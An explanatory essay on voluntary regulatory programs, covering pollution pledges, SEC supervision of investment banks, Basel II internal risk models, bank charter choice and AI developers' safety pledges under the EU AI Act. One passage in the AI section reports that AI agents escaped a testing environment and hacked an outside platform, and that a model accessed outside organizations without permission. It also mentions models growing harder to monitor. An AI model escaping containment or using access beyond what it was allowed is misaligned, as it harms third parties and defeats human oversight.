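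Firms also joined with audiences other than regulators in mind. In a fuller study than Blackman's, Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues (2010) found that exporters, government suppliers and large plants were more likely to join.

### Why the outsiders are a poor comparison group

If a program changes how regulators treat nonmembers, the conduct of nonmembers no longer shows what members would have done without the program. Suppose 20 of a sector's 100 plants comply before a program starts. Ten of the 20 join, and regulators shift inspections from them to nonmembers, which leads 10 of the 80 violators to comply. The program has raised the number of compliant plants from 20 to 30.

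A researcher who compared the two groups afterwards would find that all the members comply and only 22 percent of the outsiders do, and might credit the program with the 78-point gap. A more careful researcher who compared changes over time would find that members had not improved while outsiders' compliance had risen by 11 points, and might conclude that joining lowers compliance. Adjusting for differences between the groups before the program would not help, because the error comes from what happens to outsiders afterwards.

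Blackman and colleagues found that former members and other Mexican plants were fined at similar rates, and concluded that the program had no large, lasting effect on its members. That may be right, but the similar rates are hard to interpret because the nonparticipants may have been improving as well, and because how often a plant is fined also depends on how often inspectors visit it.

Comparing members with outsiders can overstate how much relief members received. If inspectors moved a visit from a member of the 33/50 program to an outsider, the gap between the two grew by two visits, although the member was spared only one. Some of the 37 percent reduction in inspections that Innes and Sam estimated for 1995 could therefore reflect extra inspections of outsiders.

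Comparing whole sectors or areas, as Foster and Gutierrez did, avoids much of this problem because each one contains both members and outsiders. But sectors share a limited number of inspectors. If PROFEPA kept up its visits to cement plants by cutting visits to shoe factories, the cleaner air around the cement plants overstates the national benefit.

### Honest audits and inspectors who respond

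The sorting in Mexico depends on auditors refusing certificates to plants that don't comply. If auditors sold certificates at a flat price below the expected fine, the plants with the highest compliance costs would buy them. Plants that could comply cheaply would stay out, so the agency would send its spare inspectors to the cleanest plants in the sector and find few violations. But inspectors found violations in 62 percent of inspections in the average sector in 2003–06, so widespread sale of false certificates seems unlikely, though some plants may still have bought them.

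Foster and Gutierrez argue that most of the auditors were large firms with reputations to protect, and that competitors had reason to report a corrupt auditor because it could lose its license. They did not test this. They also cite research from India, where environmental auditors were often corrupt. Auditors and plants there behaved differently once random checks of the audits affected the auditors' pay.

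The benefit also depends on inspectors using the time freed by members to visit other plants, and on those plants responding. A regulator does not have to visit every outsider. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when regulators fined one plant, other plants under the same regulator responded nearly as strongly as the fined plant. But the sectors where the model predicts inspectors will go may be the hardest to change. In *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection, but by less in industries where pollution control is expensive.

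Where regulators can't inspect firms, those that stay out of a pledge risk no penalty, and those that join have little reason to keep their promises. Blackman describes four agreements that regulators in the Mexican city of León made with its roughly 1,200 leather tanneries between 1987 and 1997. The tanneries promised to control their pollution in return for a temporary amnesty from enforcement. Until 1998 the city had no standards for what they could pour into its sewers, and the state agency later had only seven inspectors to cover all kinds of pollution. The tanneries broke nearly all their promises. The main exception was that most of them installed settling tanks under the first agreement. The city needed these tanks to keep its sewers from clogging.

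## Banks and brokers that chose their supervisory regime

Financial regulators also let firms choose how they are supervised. Some choices change how a firm calculates its required capital, the funding from owners that absorbs losses before lenders do. American banks can choose their main supervisor.

Lighter oversight is harder to make work in finance than in pollution control. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but the risk in a loan may stay hidden for years, until the borrower stops paying. A bank can make dangerous loans without breaking a rule, so regulators can learn little from a clean record about how much harm the bank could do.

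Fines also deter less because a failed bank has nothing left to pay them with. Suppose a bank has capital of 3 for every 100 of assets and makes a bet with a 10 percent chance of losing 20. If the bet fails, the owners lose 3 and the lenders or taxpayers lose the other 17. The expected loss is 2, but the owners bear only 0.3 of it, and a fine can't make up the difference. Lenders that lose money may then fail too, or stop lending to similar firms.

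### What investment banks accepted, and what they gained

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, started a voluntary program called Consolidated Supervised Entities. The SEC already supervised broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. But a broker-dealer was only one part of an investment bank such as Lehman Brothers, which might have had a thousand subsidiaries. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division responsible for the program from 2006 to 2009, said in the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2021) that bad bets elsewhere in the group could bring down a sound broker-dealer, and that the SEC had no authority to examine those bets.

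In exchange for the capital requirements in the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), the parent company had to run a risk management system for the whole group, report regularly on its finances and risks, and let the SEC examine it and any affiliates that had no other main regulator. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) lists two further conditions. The group needed capital of at least 10 percent of its assets, weighted by risk under the international Basel standards for banks, and enough liquid assets to survive a year without new unsecured loans.

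In return, the SEC relaxed its rule on how the broker-dealer calculated net capital, the cushion of liquid assets that broker-dealers have to hold. Under the standard method, a firm starts with its net worth and subtracts a fixed percentage, or "haircut", for each type of security it owns. Members could instead calculate these deductions with their own models. For market risk, the model estimated the ten-trading-day loss that the firm had only a 1 percent chance of exceeding, and the firm multiplied that loss by at least three to get the deduction. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (Kwak, 2012) quotes the SEC's estimate that deductions would fall by about 40 percent on average.

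Like Project XL, the program changed the rule itself. Members accepted more supervision of the parent company in exchange for a lighter requirement on the subsidiary.

The firms also joined because the European Union required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the whole group or face restrictions on their European business. Sirri said the investment banks could have met this requirement by buying a small bank, which would have put them under the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They didn't want the Federal Reserve as their supervisor, and the EU agreed to accept the SEC.

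The program was designed for the five largest American investment banks, and all of them joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Their membership therefore doesn't show which of them were careful, and no similar firm stayed out to serve as a comparison. Citigroup and JPMorgan also adopted the new capital method but stayed under the Federal Reserve. To qualify, a broker-dealer needed at least $1 billion of capital before deductions, which was mainly a test of size.

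### Bear Stearns and the end of the program

The SEC had about 25 people working on the program in 2008. Roughly 13 monitored the firms, in teams of three per firm, and seven carried out inspections. The program had more staff per member than Performance Track, but each member was a global group that traded complicated securities. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, the SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them.

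Before Bear Stearns joined the program, SEC staff knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and exceeded the firm's own limits. The staff later learned that the firm had too few risk managers, that some of them lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that the firm was unable or unwilling to update its models as conditions changed. They did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. An economist working for the inspector general found no sign that the staff had pressed the firm to raise capital before March 2008. He concluded that they had acted as if they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio was above 10 percent.

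In the second week of March 2008, rumors spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. By Friday it needed emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on Sunday it agreed to be sold to JPMorgan. By its own figures, it had met the program's capital requirements throughout. Its liquid assets had grown from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March. The program's plans covered a firm that could no longer borrow without collateral, but lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against high-quality securities. Sirri later testified that no parent company's pool of liquid assets can withstand a run (ThinkAdvisor, 2009).

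Bear Stearns appeared careful when judged by its compliance, but it was one of the most dangerous firms in the country. The inspector general concluded that the program had failed in its mission, but did not claim that poor supervision had caused the firm's collapse.

By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision. SEC chairman Christopher Cox then ended the SEC's voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entities (CSE) program. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the past six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that firms' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked had weakened the program's perceived mandate.

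The freedom to leave probably made supervisors more timid, but it can't explain the whole failure. A firm that left would have needed another supervisor to keep its European business running normally, so it had a reason to stay. Firms under compulsory supervision also got into serious trouble. Cox told Congress that month, in testimony published by the SEC, that the program's measures of capital and liquidity came from commercial banking, where the results were similarly unfortunate. Bear Stearns would still have been in compliance under a compulsory program with the same measures.

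Congress later abolished the SEC's legal framework for supervising investment bank groups. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Supervised Investment Bank Holding Company Rules*, a securities firm that needs a group-wide supervisor to satisfy a foreign regulator can now choose to register with the Federal Reserve instead.

### Whether the 2004 rule removed a limit on borrowing

According to many accounts of the financial crisis, the 2004 rule let investment banks raise their borrowing from 12 times their capital to 33 times. Lo's *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012) traces the claim to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, a former SEC official. The *New York Times* published a similar account that October, and several prominent economists and legal scholars repeated it.

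The claim is wrong about the limit. The SEC's rule capped a broker-dealer's debt at 15 times its net capital, with a warning level at 12, but the cap covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to large broker-dealers. They used a different test, which required net capital of at least 2 percent of what their customers owed them. The figure of 33 to 1 was for Bear Stearns as a whole, and before the program the SEC had set no capital requirement for parent companies. Lo also cites GAO figures on four of the five investment banks. At the end of 1998, three of them had assets of at least 28 times their equity, a higher ratio than at the end of 2006.

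Sirri made the same correction in a 2009 speech. The net capital rule involves two calculations, one of how much capital a broker-dealer needs and one of how much it has. The 12-to-1 restriction is part of the first, which the SEC did not change. The SEC's main changes in 2004 were to how a broker-dealer calculates the capital it has.

Kwak replies that a change to the second calculation can still allow more borrowing. Suppose a broker-dealer has a net worth of $10 billion and deductions of $5 billion, which leaves net capital of $5 billion. If using its own models cuts the deductions by 40 percent, to $3 billion, its net capital rises to $7 billion although its business hasn't changed. It can then send $2 billion to its parent and still report net capital of $5 billion. The parent can use the money to support a larger business elsewhere in the group.

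Kwak adds that leverage rose at all of these firms after 2004. He finds the comparison with 1998 less reassuring than Lo does, because Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, was in crisis that year. But he does not know how much the rule contributed to the rise in leverage, and thinks it may not have been much.

The rule therefore gave members a lighter capital requirement but removed no cap on leverage. Whether the exchange was bad depends on what would have happened without the program. According to Sirri, the SEC could not have stopped the parent companies from borrowing, with or without it. If the firms would otherwise have had no effective supervisor at the parent level, the SEC accepted less capital in one subsidiary in return for information about the whole group, then made little use of that information. If they would have moved to the Federal Reserve, the program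 may have kept them from a stricter supervisor.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulators made a similar offer on the capital that banks must hold against loans. Under the Basel II standards, which European countries introduced from 2007, a bank could keep using fixed risk weights or, with its regulator's approval, use its own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. A bank that used its own estimates could hold less capital if it reported lower risk.

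A bank can greatly reduce the capital it needs by reporting a lower chance of default. Under the Basel II formula for a typical corporate loan (a two-and-a-half-year term and a 45 percent loss if the borrower defaults), a bank that estimates a 1 percent chance of default over the next year needs about $74,000 of capital for a $1 million loan. If it reports 0.5 percent, it needs about $56,000. A regulator can't tell from one loan which estimate was right, because the borrower will probably repay in either case. Only the default rate on many loans over several years shows whether the bank's estimates were too low.

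Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany. Mainly large banks adopted models, probably because they could spread the high cost of building one over more loans. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending, taking business from smaller banks that had kept the fixed weights. The study distinguishes the banks that adopted models by their size rather than by how careful they were.

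Banks moved to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the fixed weights. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to study how the adopters behaved. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that the estimates banks used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The rules assigned significantly lower risk to loans made under the models, yet these loans defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the fixed weights.

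Three findings suggest that the banks did not understate risk merely because they built their models in good years before a recession. A recession should also have thrown off the estimates for loans under the traditional approach, but *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study based on the German credit register, found no such error for those loans. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that their loan officers knew the risk was higher than the regulatory models estimated. Finally, the 2022 version by Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it.

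Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower under one agreement and so should report about the same chance of default. But banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the difference was larger for big, risky and opaque loans. In the 2014 version of the study, the gap in estimated default rates could reach one percentage point across a bank's portfolio.

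Plosser and Santos found that a given bank tended to report lower risk when it had less capital. They controlled for lasting differences between banks, so the pattern does not arise just because weakly capitalized banks are consistently worse at judging risk. These banks' risk estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, as one would expect if the estimates left out something that lenders knew.

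The largest American banks had to develop these models, so the US study shows how banks behave under such a system rather than which ones choose it. Both studies point to moral hazard in reporting. The banks that most need a larger capital cushion have the most reason to report that they don't need one, whereas firms that disclose violations under the EPA's Audit Policy give the regulator information that counts against them.

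### Banks that choose their supervisor

An American bank can hold a national charter, which puts it under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), or a state charter, which puts it under a state agency together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It can switch between the two. Most of the important rules are the same, so the choice matters most if supervisors apply them differently.

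In 2014 Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi showed that federal examiners are stricter than state examiners with the same banks. To rule out a selection effect, they studied state-chartered banks that alternate between federal and state examinations on a schedule fixed in advance. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

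Banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal examiners, who were stricter, than under state examiners. In states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received in the crisis. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. They linked the leniency partly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller budgets. The link between leniency and bank failures is less certain than the difference between state and federal ratings, because states with lenient examiners may differ in other ways.

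A lenient rating can also reduce oversight, because small banks with good ratings can go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12. If the examiner overlooked a problem, the next chance to find it then comes later.

The rotation shows what a bank could gain from an easier supervisor, but not whether banks switch to get one. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that banks that had changed charters received better ratings from their new supervisors than similar banks already under those supervisors. One possible explanation is that supervisors compete for banks, which bring them fees and influence. Another is that banks switch when their prospects are improving in ways the data don't capture.

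If banks switch because they expect a bad rating, the most lenient supervisor attracts the banks that most need strict supervision. Since 2010, federal law has generally prevented a bank from changing charters while it is under a formal enforcement order, but a bank can still switch before examiners act.

### More capital in exchange for simpler reports

Since 2020, small American banks have been able to choose simpler capital rules. Their eligibility depends on how much capital they hold rather than on how well they promise to manage risk. The ordinary rules require a bank to weight its assets by risk and report several capital ratios. A bank that chooses the community bank leverage ratio reports only that ratio, which is its core ("tier 1") capital divided by its average total assets. If the ratio is high enough, regulators presume that the bank meets all the other capital requirements.

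The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) limits eligibility to banks with less than $10 billion in assets, trading positions of no more than 5 percent of assets, and off-balance-sheet commitments of no more than 25 percent of assets. Until July 2026, a bank also needed a leverage ratio above 9 percent. Under the ordinary rules, a bank needs a leverage ratio of only 5 percent to count as well capitalized on that measure, but it must also pass the risk-weighted tests.

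In mid-2025, 84 percent of community banks were eligible, but only 48 percent of those had joined, or about two in five of all community banks. About half of eligible banks with less than $1 billion in assets had joined, compared with a quarter of the larger ones. Joining probably saves a similar amount of paperwork at banks of different sizes, so the saving matters more to a small bank. A larger bank may also need the full calculations for its own purposes, or continue doing them in case it stops qualifying.

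Holding more capital is costly, but not necessarily more so for a risky bank than for a safe one. The ordinary rules already make risky banks hold more capital, so a flat ratio adds least to their requirement. The table shows this for three banks with assets of 100. It covers only tier 1 capital, which must equal at least 5 percent of a bank's total assets and 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets for the bank to count as well capitalized.

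| Average risk weight of the bank's assets | Capital needed under ordinary rules | Extra capital needed at 9% | Extra capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 8 | 1 | 0 |

If all three banks held only the minimum, the offer would appeal most to the one with the riskiest assets. The verified pledge in the earlier example had the opposite effect because it cost careless firms more. A member can also move into riskier loans without having to raise its capital, and the regulator no longer receives the risk-weighted figures that might reveal the change.

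Most community banks hold far more capital than the minimum. The median member's ratio was 11.9 percent in mid-2025, so the condition required no change from a typical member. It mainly kept out banks with thin capital. The regulators report that the overwhelming majority of members have operated safely since 2020, but they don't compare members with eligible banks that stayed out, so we can't tell from this whether the choice attracted safer banks.

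The regulators finalized a lower requirement in April 2026, partly to encourage more banks to join. Since July 1, the ratio has had to exceed only 8 percent, the lowest level the law allows. This makes another 477 banking organizations eligible and raises the eligible share to 95 percent. None of the roughly 30 comments they received opposed the cut.

Lowering the required leverage ratio may not attract many of the banks that already qualified. During the pandemic the requirement fell to 8 percent in 2020 and was 8.5 percent in 2021 before returning to 9 percent, yet the share of eligible banks that had joined stayed about the same. Those banks knew the cut was temporary, so a permanent one could have more effect, but it won't help much if the reduction in paperwork is too small to interest them.

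The 2026 rule also gives members that stop qualifying four quarters, instead of two, to qualify again or return to the ordinary rules. They can't use this grace period if they have already spent eight of the previous twenty quarters in it. A member whose ratio falls to 7 percent or less must return to the ordinary rules at once. OSHA and the EPA largely let officials make similar decisions about their programs' members, and the officials often kept doubtful members in.

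A capital requirement, then, is not clearly better than a promise at sorting careful banks from careless ones. Its advantage is that the capital absorbs losses whichever kind of bank joins. A bank whose capital equals 8 percent of its assets can lose that much before its lenders lose anything. Bear Stearns met a 10 percent requirement with equity of only about 3 percent of its total assets, because that requirement weighted assets by their estimated risk. An unweighted ratio leaves less room for optimistic estimates, although a bank can still overstate its capital by recognizing bad loans late.

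## AI developers' pledges and the promise of lighter enforcement

The European Union (EU) offers AI developers a bargain similar to the ones American agencies offered factories. Its AI Act applies to every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The European Commission enforces this part of the law through its AI Office. In July 2025 it published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

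In the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of such models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" under the law. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one of that chapter's commitments requires a company to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and provides assurance on its risks, to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy "risk culture". A careless company can draw up the list of names about as easily as a careful one. Changing its culture would take more effort, but a regulator would have trouble checking whether it had done so.

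The European Commission promises signatories "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden", along with enforcement that focuses on the code. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they also get more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which gives them regular contact with their regulator. Since the law also binds companies that don't sign, signing adds only the burden of whatever the code requires beyond the law. Any developer can join by emailing a form signed by a senior executive.

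### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list of September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The reason for the drop is unclear.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe "is heading down the wrong path". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest of the code for "overreach". No Chinese developer appears on the list of signatories.

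These refusals are weak evidence about safety. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which covers the most dangerous models, and rejected the parts on transparency and copyright. Signing is also weak evidence about safety for many of the smaller signatories, because the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them.

Signatories of a second EU code, on labeling AI-generated content, get the same promise about enforcement, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that more than 180 organizations had signed a code on these transparency rules by the end of July 2026. Many more organizations are eligible to sign the second code because it is also open to companies that only use AI systems, so the larger number of signatories doesn't show that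 it offers a better bargain.

### The first enforcement requests

For the first year, the promise of lighter enforcement was worth little because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on these models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

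Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company also risks a fine if it gives incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

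The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. Other questions concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that these went to developers that had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She also said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some.

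The Commission did not publish the list of recipients, but Virkkunen said in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported serious incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations without permission during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents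 had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing.

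### Whether signatories received any relief

Signing the code did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from questions. The Commission had promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which still allows it to question them. Similarly, OSHA exempts members of its voluntary program from routine inspections but still visits after a serious accident. Testing whether the Commission keeps its promise would require comparing the routine requests it sends to signatories with those it sends to similar companies that did not sign.

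Nobody outside the Commission can make that comparison without the list of recipients. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the code, so at least nine of the more than 30 companies that received requests had not signed. But we don't know how many eligible companies hadn't signed, so we can't work out what share of them received a request.

Even a large difference between the two groups might have nothing to do with relief. Suppose the Commission writes to every developer that has not published its training-data summary and ignores who has signed the code. In this invented example, signatories are more likely to have published one:

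| | Developers | No summary published | Share that receive a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| Outsiders | 50 | 28 | 56% |

Non-signatories receive requests for information three times as often, although signing brought no relief. The Commission's contacts with companies create a similar problem. Virkkunen said the Commission did not write to some developers because it was already talking to them, and signatories talk to it regularly through their taskforce. If the taskforce is why signatories received fewer requests, signing did reduce their paperwork, but perhaps only because they had already supplied the same information informally.

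### Pledges that offer no relief

In the last months of 2026, AI developers also signed three pledges that promise them no lighter oversight:

- Six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29. They promised internal controls on their most advanced models, outside evaluations and an independent board-level committee to review progress. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement.
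- Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The French group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.
- Several companies agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December, after King Charles III had invited developers and others to talks in Scotland. They promised that their models will be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans will stay in control. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

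The table compares the main developers' choices. For the Dumfries House Principles, it includes only the signers that LaCasse names.

| Company | EU code | Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | Not named |
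| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No | Not named |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Not named |

Meta refused to sign the EU code, the only pledge in the table that offers regulatory relief, but signed the Joint Commitment, which offers none. This makes sense if Meta cares more about a pledge's details than its reward. The EU code sets out how to comply with a law that carries large fines, whereas the Joint Commitment leaves most of the details to the companies. Meta may also have wanted good relations with the White House.

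### Whether developers were trying to prevent a law

If a pledge brings its members no regulatory relief, a natural explanation is that they joined to head off new regulation. Five days before the Joint Commitment, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the US Department of Commerce. Under the bill, companies would have faced penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

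But Congress was not close to passing a federal law in September. President Trump opposed one, and Congress was deadlocked. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technology had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". State legislatures were passing AI laws, but Duball describes their efforts as focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. In models of pre-emption, a weak threat of regulation gives firms reason to make only a pledge that demands little of them. The Joint Commitment fits that description, since a company that breaks it faces no stated penalty.

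The threat of a law grew in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. In December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed that the companies would have safety teams and outside evaluators in place by December 31, and internal controls and review committees by January 31, 2027. The greater chance of a law may have led the companies to firm up their pledge, as one would expect, but they might have set deadlines two months after signing anyway. LaCasse reports that the consequences of missing a deadline are not known.

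The signers gave other reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Joint Commitment "a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that innovation and safety do not conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies had to work together to "win safely". Trump argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them, and praised the companies' "self-policing". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the pledge as a path to a self-regulatory standard but said it left questions open.

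Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed, also published proposals for regulation shortly before the new Congress was due to meet. They were probably not trying to stop every law, though they may have hoped to replace a strict law with a milder one.

Pre-emption explains the Paris Call less well. Seven of its ten corporate signers had already signed the EU code in full, and the AI Act already bound them, so there was no European law on these models left to prevent. They may have wanted to repair their industry's reputation after the summer's incidents, and signing committed them to little because the declaration set no risk limits.

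### A model of binding safety commitments

In a model from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a pledge with penalties can work without offering any regulatory relief. Two developers race to build a valuable AI system, and in each round, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost 1, and skipping them raises a developer's speed from 1 to 1.5.

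The developers share a benefit of 4 in each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish, after about 100 rounds at normal speed, wins a prize of 10,000, and they split the prize if they tie. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it gained. If the chance of a disaster is 50 percent, the model gives these average payoffs per round:

| This developer's choice | If the other is safe | If the other is unsafe |
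|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

When the chance of a disaster is between about one third and 78 percent, each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were safe. Below that range, both gain more by being unsafe. Above it, developers that learn from each other's success tend to choose safety on their own.

Punishing every unsafe developer would solve the problem in the middle range. But when punishment is effective and takes few resources, it also discourages risk-taking in the low range, where risk-taking counts as useful innovation in the model. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only when the risk is high, but it may not know how high the risk is until the technology is widely used.

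Han and colleagues instead let developers commit to safety before they race. The commitment holds only if both accept it, and only a developer that breaks it is punished. A developer that refuses can take risks without any penalty. The model includes five strategies:

- commit, act safely if the other commits too, and punish cheats
- commit and act safely in the same way, but leave the punishing to others
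- commit and then cheat
- refuse and take risks
- refuse but act safely anyway

A developer that refuses to commit can't exploit one that follows either of the first two strategies, because both strategies involve taking risks when there is no agreement. With a 50 percent chance of disaster, two developers that keep a commitment earn 51 each, less any small cost of committing. If one refuses and both take risks, each earns only 38.5. With a 20 percent chance, they earn 61.6 each by taking risks, so refusing is more profitable. Developers can therefore decide whether to commit based on the risk, even if no regulator knows what it is.

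Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the most successful strategies. When the risk was low, developers that refused to commit and took risks did best. When the risk was in the lower part of the middle range, those that committed and punished cheats did best. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without committing.

The result depends on effective punishment. In one version, punishment slows a cheat by 1, to a speed of 0.5, and slows the honest developer who punishes it by 0.3, to 0.7, so the honest developer wins the race. If punishing instead slows the honest developer by 1, that developer stops moving, and some cheats survive in the simulation. An outside institution can also do the punishing, with similar results.

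This arrangement is almost the reverse of a pledge that earns lighter inspection. In the model, only developers that join can be penalized, so one that plans to take risks has a reason to stay out. The reward for joining is that the other developer also acts safely. The EU law binds companies whether or not they sign the code, and signing is supposed to reduce their burden, so a careless company has a reason to sign. Like the model, the Joint Commitment lets companies refuse to join, but it has no announced penalty for those that join and then break it.

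Two assumptions make the model's commitments work better than real ones probably would. In the model, developers always find out when a partner has cheated, whereas a real company can hide unsafe work. A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that caused it, while the summer's incidents harmed other organizations. With a 20 percent risk, two risk-takers together earn about 21 more per round than two safe developers. If their disasters did more harm than that to everyone else on average, society would be better off with two safe developers, but the risk-takers would still refuse to commit.

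### Whether the signatories need less oversight

In July 2025, before any company had signed the EU code, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, published outside experts' grades for seven companies' safety practices. Because of this timing, the grades can show whether signatories already differed from companies that did not sign. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta each received a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received an F.

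The three companies that later signed the whole code had the three best grades. If grades were unrelated to signing, the chance of this would be 1 in 35. The gap existed before anyone signed, so it is a selection effect. The same three companies were ahead in the next edition, that December.

The grades are based largely on what companies publish and what they tell the graders. A company that already writes detailed safety policies gets a better grade and also needs to do less to follow the code, even if its policies don't change what its engineers do. Even the best grades were poor, and none of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to control extreme risks.

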